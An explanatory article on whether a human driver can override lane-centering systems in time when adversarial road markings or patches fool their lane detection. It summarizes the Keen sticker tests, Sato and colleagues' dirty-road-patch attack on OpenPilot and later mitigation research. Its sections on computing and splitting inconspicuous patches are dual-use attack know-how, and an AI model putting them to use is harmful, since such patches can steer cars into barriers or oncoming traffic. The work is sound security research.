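# Can the driver take over in time? Human override as a safeguard against attacks on lane-keeping perception

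## Lane centering and the driver's role in it

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, whereas older lane-keeping aids nudge the wheel only when the car drifts close to a line. Carmakers usually combine it with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, so the car controls both steering and speed on suitable roads. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of research on how people use such systems, gives Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples.

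While lane centering is on, the person behind the wheel is still the driver and can take back the steering at any moment. Security researchers have made these systems steer the wrong way by putting markings or patches on the road. Tesla responded to one such demonstration in 2019 by saying that a driver can easily override the car. Whether that response is adequate depends on what happens inside the car while it steers wrongly and how much the driver has to do to correct it.

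### From camera image to wheel movement

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual lane-centering design as a series of steps that starts with a front camera. Software crops each frame to the area likely to contain lane lines. A neural network marks points along the left and right lines, and a curve-fitting step joins them into two smooth curves. Many of these networks carry some memory from one frame to the next, because lane lines barely change shape between frames.

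From there on the software steers by the two curves. It draws a desired path, typically midway between them. If the left line lies at sideways position $y_L(x)$ at a distance $x$ ahead of the car, and the right line at $y_R(x)$, the path is

$$y(x) = \frac{y_L(x) + y_R(x)}{2}$$

An error that shifts both detected lane lines by half a metre shifts the planned path by half a metre too. A control loop then calculates the steering angle needed to bring the car onto the path and keep it there. Some systems use a PID controller, which responds to the car's current deviation from the path, its accumulated deviation and how fast the deviation is changing. Others use model predictive control, which predicts the car's motion over a short distance under different steering commands and chooses the command that best follows the path.

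The last step is turning the steering wheel. The software caps how quickly the steering angle can change, partly for stability and partly because of mechanical limits. Sato and colleagues studied the December 2019 version of OpenPilot, an open-source lane-centering product. Its control loop ran 100 times a second and could change the angle by at most 0.25° each time, or 25° per second. This cap makes a single misread frame almost harmless. Sato and colleagues calculate that even if one bad frame led to a demand for 90° of steering, the wheel would turn by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrived, and the car would move sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres at about 72 km/h. An error has to persist over many frames to move the car significantly. The cap therefore prevents the car from suddenly leaving its lane, but it also means that the movement is at first too small for the driver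 to notice.

Some developers combine these steps by training one network to compute a steering angle directly from the image. An error in perceiving the road can still misdirect the car, but engineers may have no explicit lane lines to inspect afterwards.

### How a pattern on the road becomes a turn of the wheel

The later steps in this chain use the detected lines without checking them, so anything on the road surface that changes where the network places the lines also changes the path and the steering. In the 2019 demonstration, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, and Autopilot followed them as if they marked a lane. The dirty road patch attack by Sato and colleagues works on roads that do have lane lines. The patch carries a computed pattern that resembles dirt and makes lane detection output a bent lane where the real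 one is straight.

Once the perception system has detected a false, bent lane, the car steers along it even if every later step works correctly. The software draws a path down the middle of the lane, the control loop computes the right steering angle for that path, and the motor turns the wheel to match.

The driver can usually still see the real lane. Sato and colleagues left the original lane lines visible on their patches, so a person looking through the windscreen has the information that the software has lost. The argument for human override is reasonable on its face, because a driver who is watching the road is a second perception system that the patch does not fool about where the lane goes.

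### What Level 2 asks of the driver

The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full) in J3016, the standard that supplies the industry's vocabulary. For lane centering, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed together, but the driver must supervise at all times. According to the SAE chart, which PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reproduces for the general public, "You are driving" at this level even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. From Level 3 upwards, you are not driving while the feature is on, even if you are in the driver's seat.

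According to SAE (2021), someone using a Level 2 feature must "steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety", whereas the rule for Level 3 is "When the feature requests, you must drive". A Level 2 driver therefore has to notice that something is wrong, a task that falls to the car at Level 3. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, explains that Level 2 automation does not have to warn anybody, because the driver supervising it is supposed to spot the problem and step in.

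Two UN regulations, which bind carmakers in Europe and other countries that apply them but not in the United States, show how different the resulting takeovers are. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 3 lane keeping. The system must manage all situations, including failures. When it cannot continue, it must issue a "transition demand", a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and escalate it within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins a manoeuvre that brings it to a standstill. Except after a severe failure, it must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the demand started before it begins this manoeuvre.

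Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a Level 2 driver always remains responsible and must constantly monitor both the road and the system. The manufacturer must ensure that the system's actions, including those that result from failures, remain controllable for the driver, with allowance for the driver's potential reaction time. In vehicle safety engineering, controllability means how likely the people involved are to avoid harm once a fault has occurred. One way to achieve it is to limit how hard the system can steer, and the regulation caps lateral acceleration in ordinary operation at 3 m/s², a little under a third of gravity. The override is thus part of the legal design of Level 2 as well as a safeguard that a company can cite when researchers publish an attack.

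The driver's distance from the controls may be about to grow. In January 2026 delegates to a UN working party endorsed rules under which Level 2 cars could start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, as ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports. (ETSC is the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body that regards the change as risky.)

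### The stages of a takeover

In a takeover, the driver resumes control by steering, braking or switching the system off. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* lists several steps that come before the driver changes the car's motion: perceiving a warning, processing it, regaining a sense of the situation, deciding what to do, and getting hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals.

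The driver first has to notice that the car is moving sideways. The signs are a view that slides against the lane lines, a slight pull on the body, and a turning steering wheel, though the wheel is a weak warning because a lane-centering car turns it all the time. The driver then has to decide whether the car is wrong, or is following a bend or avoiding something the driver has missed, and if it is wrong, which control will correct it. Braking is an obvious reflex, but UNECE's Level 2 rules require a brake input to override only the speed control. Many cars also drop the steering assistance when the driver brakes, but the rules require that only for a steering input.

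A driver who is not already holding the wheel needs time to reach it. Any driver who turns the wheel then meets resistance, because the steering motor is still pushing towards the angle the software computed. An override is driver input that prevails over the system's command, and the Level 2 regulation caps the force it may require at 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight. Any healthy adult can apply that much force deliberately, but a hand resting on the rim probably does not apply it by accident.

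Steering back is harder than it looks because the car is by then off in heading as well as position. Its sideways speed is roughly its forward speed times the angle (in radians) between its heading and the lane. At 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, a car pointing two degrees off the lane drifts sideways at about one metre per second, even after the driver has straightened the front wheels. To stop the drift, the driver must steer past straight until the car is back in line with the lane. Until then, the lateral deviation (the sideways distance between the car's path and the path it should have followed) keeps growing.

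After taking over, the driver must steady the car. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* tracked novice, general and skilled drivers from the takeover instruction until they had finished steering around an obstacle, and divided the process into three stages: no control, overshoot and stability. Overshoot matters in traffic because a driver who steers away from a barrier on the right can end up in the lane on the left. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* also treats grabbing the wheel or brake as the middle of the process, and cites an earlier experiment in which some drivers braked but then could do nothing more to prevent a collision.

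Published figures for "takeover time" are therefore hard to compare. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on Level 3 takeovers and found that researchers use the same terms for different intervals. Some measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure until the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. That input can come well after the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, and neither point marks when the car is safe. For lane centering, the most useful measure is steering reaction time, which runs from the start of the unwanted movement to the driver's first corrective steering input. It excludes the time taken to steer back and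 steady the car.

### Warned takeovers and silent failures

Most research on takeovers studies cases in which an alert tells the driver to act, and researchers time the response from that alert. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) instead examines silent failures, in which the system makes an error without warning the driver. According to the paper, these occur when a system malfunctions, misclassifies something in the road environment, or reaches a limit it cannot detect. For example, a car might fail to sense one boundary of its lane and start following some other marking on the road. This failure involves no attacker, but it would look much the same as an attack to the driver.

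An attack on lane detection normally triggers no warning, because the system checks whether the car is centered by comparing its position with the lane lines it has detected. During an attack those lines are false, but the car follows them well, so the system measures it as centered. A lane-departure warning computed from the same lines misses the error too.

The rules on warnings do little about this, because they depend on detection. In UNECE's Level 2 regulation, a feature is in "active mode" when it "considers itself to be within its system boundaries", and the system must inform the driver of the boundaries and failures it has detected. The regulation gives sensor blockage and misalignment as examples of failures a system must detect. A patch on the road causes neither, because the camera still works and the network still returns a usable lane. The Level 3 rules have a similar gap. Under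 UNECE's Regulation No. 157, missing lane markings are among the events that call for a transition demand, but a false lane is not the same as missing markings, and the driver's ten seconds start only when something triggers the demand. The driver may still get a warning if the detected lines flicker enough for the system to give up, or if a map or a second sensor contradicts the camera.

Reaction times from warned takeovers can't be applied directly to silent ones, and it isn't obvious whether they would be too short or too long. The driver in a silent failure has no alarm to respond to, but Level 3 experiments often start with a driver watching a video, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to have been watching the road all along. Mole and colleagues cite the few laboratory studies that had tested steering without an alert. Drivers in those studies responded within about one to two seconds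 when the need was obvious, though the steering could take considerably longer to settle.

Whether a second or two is fast enough depends on the car's path as much as on the person. Mole and colleagues therefore work with time to lane crossing, the time left before the car crosses the lane boundary if nobody corrects it. Write $T_F$ for that time at the moment the failure begins and $RT$ for the driver's reaction time. The time still left when the driver acts is then

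$$T_T = T_F - RT$$

If $T_T$ is negative, the car has left its lane before the driver has done anything. If it is positive, the driver still has to correct the car's heading in the time that remains. On an empty road with a wide shoulder, a driver can react late without crashing, but next to a barrier or an oncoming lorry there may be almost no margin beyond the line. The override argument therefore depends on whether a driver who gets no warning can complete every stage of a takeover before the car reaches something it can hit, and on how often drivers are attentive enough to begin in time.

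## The case that the driver is safeguard enough

Tesla's short reply to the sticker demonstration by Tencent's Keen Security Lab contains most of the case for relying on the driver. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the test. The lab used a Model S 75 with Autopilot software from 2018 and attacked its lane detection in two ways.

Keen's researchers first tried to make a real lane line disappear. They computed patterns for the area around the left line and put matching patches on the road. The line vanished from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that Keen expected a driver to notice them. Keen concluded that it would be difficult to hide a line from a moving Tesla with anything unobtrusive, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and half-covered lines.

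A network that detects lines this readily might also detect lines that aren't there. Keen added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network reported a lane with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the real lines stop, and let the car cross with Autosteer (Tesla's lane-centering feature) switched on. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. By the middle of the intersection, it had moved so far left that it mistook the left line of its proper lane ahead for the right line, and it drove into the oncoming lane. Keen did not have to hack the car, and described the materials as easy to obtain.

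Keen gave no speed for the run, which took place in ordinary conditions, without strong light, rain or snow. GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers* says the demonstration was on a closed road, which Keen's own account does not mention. In a similar test, reported in the 2021 follow-up paper *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues sent a Model S over a marked crossroads at about 40 km/h, and it too ended up facing oncoming traffic.

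Tesla did not dispute what the car had done. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with the lab's findings, the company pointed out that the researchers had altered the road. It called the result "not a real-world concern" because a driver "can easily override Autopilot at any time" with the wheel or the brakes, and should always be prepared to. Hope (2023), in *Tesla Issues Response Defending Autopilot*, reports that Tesla responded to a newspaper story about fatal Autopilot crashes by again saying that the driver remains in control regardless of the situation.

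### The argument spelled out

Tesla's reply takes two sentences. With the steps filled in, and with the help of what other makers have published, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Overriding the system is mechanically easy.
2. The makers cap how hard the software can steer, so the car cannot swerve faster than a driver can answer.
3. The makers tell drivers to watch the road and be ready to act.
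4. An attacker needs access to the road, and anyone who has it can cause a crash by simpler means.
5. Nobody is known to have done this to an ordinary driver.

The argument does not depend on drivers being perfect. If false markings are rare and most drivers correct the car, the share of trips on which a car leaves its lane uncorrected is the product of two small numbers, which is smaller than either.

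Lane centering also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it, for example at roadworks, and drivers routinely correct them. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the current owner's manual for the company's more ambitious Level 2 system, treats the need for drivers to step in as a normal part of using the system. Critics who doubt that a driver can correct for a sticker have to explain why the same driver copes with roadworks. One possible answer is that ordinary mistakes happen wherever the markings are bad, whereas an attacker can choose a dangerous place, as with Keen's stickers, which led straight towards oncoming traffic. Roadworks also have cones and signs, which give a driver some reason to expect trouble.

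### Easy to override, slow to swerve

There is good evidence that overriding is easy. According to the US edition of Tesla's *Autosteer* chapter, the feature cancels when the driver presses the brake, presses a button on the steering wheel or takes over the steering. According to the Japanese edition, "even a slight amount" of turning force on the wheel cancels it. Drivers can override Ford's BlueCruise by applying torque to the wheel or cancel it with the brake pedal, according to slides by Nold (2023), of Ford's German company. Ford's instructions to customers also list two buttons.

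In both Teslas and Fords, pressing the brake turns off the steering assistance, which is more than UNECE's Level 2 rules require. Taking over by steering is slightly less complete on a Tesla, because one setting leaves cruise control on afterwards.

comma.ai, the company behind OpenPilot, has published a more careful version of the argument than Tesla's. Its current *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, by stepping on the brake or pressing the cancel button, and the car "must not alter its trajectory too quickly for the driver to safely react". To meet the second requirement comma.ai limits the steering in line with two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. It translates the sideways limits into a time: the car needs 0.9 seconds of the hardest permitted steering to move one metre off its path. That is the worst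 case, and a car following a gently bent false lane would take longer.

In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an older blog post, comma.ai explains how it enforces these rules. A small device called the panda sits between OpenPilot's computer and the car. It passes on control commands only while a variable named "controls_allowed" is set, and pressing the brake must always clear that variable immediately. The panda also restricts which steering commands it passes on because, as comma.ai puts it, "Cars can overpower humans". None of this code runs on the computer that interprets the camera image. comma.ai therefore tells people who modify OpenPilot that they can change the neural network as long as they leave the panda and the driver monitoring alone.

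The makers' best technical argument is probably that comma.ai designed the panda on the assumption that the network might output anything. A patch on the road can corrupt the network's output, but the panda applies the same limits whether the network was fooled or badly trained.

Keen's other experiments help show how much these limits matter. The researchers also broke into the Model S's Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. Tencent Keen Security Lab reported that, with cruise control on at high speed, they could control the steering "without limitations". Stickers on a road give an attacker much less control, because they can only cause steering that the car's own software is allowed to command. This difference may explain why Tesla patched the weakness behind the gamepad attack but responded to the sticker attack with a reminder about the driver's role.

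It is harder to establish how tight the cap is on other makers' cars. Tesla's Japanese Autosteer chapter warns that "Steering is limited when Autosteer is enabled", so the car may not manage tight turns, but the US edition has no such sentence. UNECE's cap on sideways acceleration does not bind carmakers in the United States either. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward". A swerve can feel sudden and still be within a cap, but a maker that gives this warning can't assume that the car always moves slowly enough for the driver to take over.

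### Claims about machines and claims about people

comma.ai's blog post is useful for another reason, which is that it separates the parts of the argument that engineers can guarantee from the part they can't. The company enforces the brake cut-off and the steering limits in code. Whether the driver is paying attention, it writes, "obviously depends on the driver", and the most it can do is monitor and nag.

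Ease of overriding is a property of the machine that an engineer can measure with a force gauge and a stopwatch, and the systems described here do appear easy to override. But when Tesla uses the word "easily", it also assumes something about the driver, since a light touch is enough only once the driver has a hand on the wheel and has decided to turn it.

The steering cap involves a claim about the car, the 0.9 seconds, and a claim about people, that a driver can safely react to a car moving at that rate. Inspecting the panda's code can't confirm the second claim. That takes experiments with drivers, and BMW has run a road study of the question. The makers' argument depends heavily on this second claim, but Tesla's reply leaves it out altogether. Tesla says that a driver can override the car "at any time", which is true even when it is too late for an override to help.

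The argument requires drivers to actually be ready to take over, and makers' instructions to stay ready don't show that they are. comma.ai does not think readiness would be enough. On its safety page it calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient", and gives this as the reason for adding the limits.

The remaining premises are also about people. They cover what an attacker who wants to cause a crash would choose to do, and what attacks anyone has carried out so far.

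### What makers tell drivers

The makers are clear about the driver's duty and agree on it. Tesla describes Autosteer as a hands-on feature and tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and "always be prepared to take immediate action". It tells users of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) more bluntly, "You are driving Model Y at all times." Tesla also recommends that owners practise disengaging the system somewhere safe, away from other road users. In giving this sensible advice, Tesla concedes that taking over is a skill as well as a duty.

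Ford and General Motors ask for the same attention but not for hands on the wheel. In a notice filed with the US safety regulator, Ford says that BlueCruise does not replace the driver's attention, judgment or need to control the vehicle, and that drivers should "Always watch the road and be prepared to resume control". Ford also tells customers in *Why am I getting a “Watch the road” warning with BlueCruise?* that they are still responsible for staying alert. According to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today*, from August 2026, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to steer again. Nearly 750,000 vehicles on the road have Super Cruise. Chevrolet, one of GM's brands, asks the driver to "act as a supervisor for the system".

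Hands-free driving slightly weakens the makers' case. When Tesla wrote in 2019 that the driver could easily override Autopilot, it could assume that a driver who followed the manual already had hands on the wheel. A BlueCruise or Super Cruise driver can follow every instruction and still have to reach for the wheel first. Ford and GM can reply that their systems monitor the driver's eyes, and that a driver who is looking at the road will see the car drift. Replacing hands on the wheel with eye monitoring may well be a good trade, but it makes the safeguard depend on the monitoring camera as well as on the driver.

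The manuals also support a defence that Tesla's 2019 reply did not use. Tesla now describes Autosteer as intended for multi-lane roads with clear lane markings, and Keen ran its test at an intersection, where the markings stop. A driver who followed that advice would not have had Autosteer on there. The defence does not cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla offers for any type of road, including city streets and intersections. Keen's result may not apply to that system either, since Keen tested 2018 software and the same stickers might not affect a current Tesla.

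### The attacker's alternatives

FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, who largely agreed with Tesla. Dans thought Keen's findings might justify some changes to the car, but described the stickers as a deliberate modification of the road, "more akin to a booby trap" than a bug. Dans added that it would be extremely difficult to say where a maker's duty to guard against such interference should stop.

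Dans has a point. Someone with enough time to paste stickers in an intersection could also spill oil there or leave a concrete block in the lane. Those methods work on every car and require no knowledge of neural networks, and even an attentive driver could do little about them by taking over. Nobody expects carmakers to protect cars against concrete blocks, so it is fair to ask why they should have to protect them against stickers.

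Stickers have some advantages for an attacker, though. A concrete block is obvious to the next driver and to the police, while Jing and colleagues tricked their Model S with markings they describe as very unobtrusive. Stickers also affect only cars that are steering themselves, so other drivers have nothing to report.

They also stay where they are, which changes the arithmetic. Suppose that each driver independently has a probability $p$ of failing to correct the car in time, and that $n$ susceptible cars cross the marking before somebody removes it. The chance that at least one driver fails is

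$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the safeguard fails for 1% of drivers ($p$) and 100 susceptible cars pass ($n$), the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, but a safeguard that works for 99 drivers in 100 can still leave a busy road dangerous. The makers' case is strongest where few susceptible cars pass, or where a marking soon wears off or draws attention.

Tesla stated in its 2019 reply that in many years it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in Keen's report. The company was responding to the gamepad attack at that point, but its wording also covers the stickers. The statement is decent evidence that such attacks were not common, but weaker evidence that there were none, because a driver who corrects a car drifting across a junction will probably blame the car and drive on without looking for stickers.

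## The case that the car leaves its lane before the driver can act

Tesla's 2019 reply to Keen addressed whether a driver can override the car, but not whether the driver can do so in time. Sato and colleagues designed their dirty road patch attack around that gap. They assumed a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over, and tried to get the car out of its lane before that driver could respond. Their experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and used OpenPilot software from 2019, which comma.ai has long since replaced, so the results are best read as history. Later researchers adopted their test of the override argument, and it is still in use.

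### What counted as a successful attack

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car reached its lane line in less than 2.5 seconds. They calculated the distance for a Toyota RAV4 driving down the middle of a lane of standard American width. If the lane is $L$ metres wide and the car, including its mirrors, is $C$ metres wide, the gap on each side is

$$\frac{L - C}{2}$$

A car centred in its lane reaches the lane line after drifting 0.735 metres in a 3.6-metre highway lane, or 0.285 metres in a 2.7-metre lane on a local road. The second distance is slightly less than the length of a sheet of A4 paper.

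They estimated that an average driver takes 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. They also assumed that the car travels at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead. The attacker was assumed to own the same lane-centering system, know its software in detail and have recorded the target road while driving along it.

### Computing the patch

A single misread frame barely moves the car, so the patch has to cause errors in frame after frame. Designing such a patch is hard because the camera's view in each frame depends on how far the car has already turned. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the drive as part of computing the patch. Their program starts from a recording of an ordinary drive along the road and pastes a candidate patch into the first frame. It runs OpenPilot's lane detection and steering on that frame, uses a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where the car would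 go, and shifts and rotates the next frame to match. After processing the whole recording this way, it adjusts the patch and starts again.

Each adjustment is meant to bend the path that the software plans to follow. Let $\rho_t(d)$ be the sideways position of the planned path at a distance $d$ ahead of the car in frame $t$. The program adds up the slope of the path over all these points and frames:

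$$\sum_{t}\sum_{d} \rho_t'(d)$$

The path bends left or right depending on whether the program raises or lowers this sum. The program also penalises brightening the patch, and a larger penalty makes the patch less conspicuous. To keep the pattern looking like dirt, the program uses only shades of grey and keeps every part darker than the lane lines. In the main tests, at least half of the patch also had to stay the colour of plain asphalt.

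### Eighty scenarios and a cardboard wall

For the main test, Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips from recordings of a RAV4 driving between San Jose and San Francisco, half on highways and half on local roads. They ran one attack to the left and one to the right on each clip, for a total of 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and up to 36 metres long, and were only added to the footage digitally.

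The least conspicuous patches succeeded against OpenPilot 0.7.0 in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, and the car reached the lane line in 0.903 seconds on average. The two more visible versions succeeded in all 80, with averages of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. The steering limits comma.ai now publishes would still permit departures this fast, since by its own calculation the hardest permitted steering moves a car one metre in 0.9 seconds.

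When Sato and colleagues shortened the patch to 12 metres, the success rate fell to about 66%. They also tried drawing solid white lines in the same area, a stronger version of Keen's sticker attack, but even the best placement worked in only 54% of scenarios at 36 metres and 2.5% at 12 metres. This supports part of the makers' case. Where a road has proper lane lines, a few stickers are unlikely to do much, and an attacker needs a large and carefully computed object. The object can be split up, though. Eight separate pieces, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, still succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios, although the average time rose to 1.28 seconds.

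To test whether a printed patch would look the same through a real camera as one pasted into footage, Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at them. The software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, compared with the 23.4° they had computed, and 0.9° to the right when they removed the patch. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, from roughly sunset to an overcast midday.

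In tests with OpenPilot 0.6.6 connected to a driving simulator, the car kept its lane when there was no patch. With the patch, on a simulated highway at 65 mph (about 105 km/h), it hit a concrete barrier to its left in every run, after 0.97 seconds on average. On a local road at 45 mph, it hit an oncoming truck in every run, after 1.36 seconds. The average deviation in the highway runs peaked at 0.76 metres, only 2.5 centimetres more than needed to touch the lane line, so the barrier must have stood almost on the line. A shoulder would have given the car more room before a collision.

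The last test used a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry running OpenPilot on a dead-end road. Sato and colleagues put cardboard boxes just outside the lane and drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h), the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage. They replaced the output of lane detection with false lanes recorded in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten trials, five times with its front and five times with its side, and neither its warnings nor its automatic braking prevented a collision. In ten trials without the false lanes, the car never touched the boxes.

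These trials show what the car does when nobody corrects it, and the makers never denied that an uncorrected car can leave its lane. The override argument depends on whether the driver can take over in time, and the researchers assumed how quickly a driver would react rather than testing it.

### Would a driver see the patch coming?

Reaction time hardly matters if a driver distrusts a dirty patch of road, because the driver can take over before reaching it. Sato and colleagues checked this possibility with an online survey of 100 people with driving experience, 79 of whom had used a lane-centering system. Participants imagined that the system was steering and looked at a series of pictures from the driver's seat, showing moments from three seconds to one second before the car would reach the lane line. At each picture they said whether they would take over. The researchers did not mention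 attacks, and they excluded anyone who would have taken over on the same road without a patch.

Even with the most visible patch, fewer than 25% of participants chose to take over before it began to affect the car. For the two subtler versions, fewer than 15% would have taken over 2.5 seconds before the lane departure, about the same share as for a clean patch with no pattern. Most people seem not to expect a dirty road surface to disrupt the car's lane-keeping.

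Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, got a similar result from 100 American car owners. Participants who were shown a dirty patch and a doctored stop sign were more confident that the car could cope with the patch than with the sign. Some then watched a simulated car cross the patch and run into a truck. They wanted to take over, but did not attribute the crash to an attack.

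Both surveys make it unlikely that many drivers would take over before the car begins to move sideways. They provide little evidence about the driver's main chance to save the car, which comes in the next second, when the movement gives a driver who saw no danger in the dirt a new reason to act. Still pictures can't test that reaction, and people answering a survey aren't holding a steering wheel.

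### Where the 2.5 seconds comes from

Sato and colleagues took the 2.5-second limit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' handbook for commercial drivers, not from an experiment on lane centering. The handbook gives an average of 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. They also looked at British official guidance and US National Safety Council figures, which both use three seconds, and chose the lowest number to avoid exaggerating the attack.

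Official reaction times may be a poor source for a cautious estimate. People who teach safe driving have good reason to assume a slow reaction, because a learner who plans for one leaves more room. In a study of attacks, however, assuming a slower driver makes it easier for an attack to count as successful. Choosing the lowest of several official figures was careful, but it only reduces this problem.

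The handbook figure also concerns braking. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the time to start braking is a fair stand-in for the time to take back the wheel. They reason that drivers ordinarily steer all the time and brake only when needed, but when lane centering is on, they steer only when needed too.

The analogy is reasonable for hands-free systems such as BlueCruise and Super Cruise, where the driver has to move a hand to the wheel much as they would move a foot to the brake. It fits less well when the driver follows Tesla's instructions and keeps their hands on the wheel, because they don't have to reach for it and can feel it turn.

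Sato and colleagues nevertheless consider 2.5 seconds a conservative reaction time, because people come to rely on automation and probably react more slowly when using it. They cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working, and news reports of Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. But evidence about drivers who rely on the automation or fall asleep doesn't support their original claim that even a fully attentive person would be too slow. Manufacturers can address inattention with better driver monitoring, but monitoring helps much less if alert drivers would also react too late.

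The driver's exact reaction time matters less for the main result than for weaker attacks. In the main result, the cars reached the line in about 0.9 seconds on average, so even a driver who began to steer after one second, the fast end of the range that Mole and colleagues cite for obvious steering failures, would usually have been slightly late. With only six pieces of patch, the success rate fell to 76.3% and the average time rose to 1.63 seconds, so some attentive drivers might react in time.

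The comparison also leaves out two delays that support the researchers' case. The car's time to reach the line includes a period when the drift is too small to notice, and the driver's first correction doesn't stop the drift at once. However, a car that touches a line has not yet hit anything.

### A borrowed number

Later papers have reused the 2.5-second reaction time so often that it can look like an established fact about lane centering. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) applies it to attacks that use shadows as false lane markings. In those tests, the driver had enough time at some combinations of speed and shadow length but not others, and had less time at higher speeds. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues gave their simulated driver the same average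 reaction time, citing Sato and colleagues among their sources. Because these papers reuse the original assumption, they don't independently support it.

The most problematic result for the criterion comes from roads that nobody has tampered with. *LanEvil* (2024) tested lane detection in simulated scenes with features such as shadows, tyre marks and damaged surfaces, and counted a failure when OpenPilot moved more than 0.285 metres off course within 2.5 seconds. Road damage could cause this in 92.31% of the frames. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, extended this work to driving systems built on models that combine images and language, and again found that such features could lead OpenPilot to make wrong driving decisions.

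This may show that lane detection is fragile even without an attacker, but if OpenPilot strayed this readily on real damaged roads, its users would be correcting it constantly. Either the simulated scenes are harsher than real ones, or drivers routinely correct a deviation of 0.285 metres without crashing. In both cases, the car meeting the criterion is weaker evidence that the driver could not have prevented harm.

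### One system, tested in parts

Sato and colleagues tested only OpenPilot, because it was the only production lane-centering system with public code. They argue that other systems built on neural networks probably share the weakness. This is plausible, but they had no way to test a Tesla or a Cadillac. Even among three versions of OpenPilot, a patch computed for one worked on another only 63% of the time on average.

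Sato and colleagues also never drove a real car over a real patch. They state on their project website that they had no private track and that OpenPilot would not engage at lower speeds. Instead, they added a digital patch to real footage, filmed a printed patch with a stationary camera on a tripod, and fed a real Camry false lanes from a simulator. Each result makes the next more believable, but the attack could still fail when a real patch, camera and car have to work together at speed, on a road with worn paint and passing traffic.

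An attack that fools one component may not change how the whole car drives. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) cite earlier work in which attacks fooled one component more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the behaviour of the complete driving system. This objection applies less to Sato and colleagues' study than to most, because they simulated the steering as well as the lane detection.

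Sato and colleagues began informing 13 companies, including carmakers, of their findings in August 2020, and ten replied that they had started to investigate.

### What has changed since

OpenPilot is now a very different system. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts its current production model, the network has about 380 million parameters and plans a path directly. The lane detection network in version 0.7.0 had about 4 million. The 2020 success rates may not apply to the new model, but its size doesn't show that it is safe. Chen and colleagues studied a fairly recent version, 0.9.7, and every simulated attack ended in an accident when nothing intervened. However, they imitated a working patch by altering the network's output directly, so their results don't show whether a real patch would still work against it.

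Researchers have also found ways to weaken the attack. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found, using 20 highway recordings, that some lane detection networks resist the same kind of patch better than others. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) describes software that estimated the network's uncertainty and planned and steered accordingly, which cut the deviation by 55% to 90%. In *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, Sato, Wang and colleagues compared the detected lane with the shape of the road on an ordinary online map. The check caught 89% of the attacks but also raised a false alarm in 12% of normal driving, which is far too often for drivers to trust the warning.

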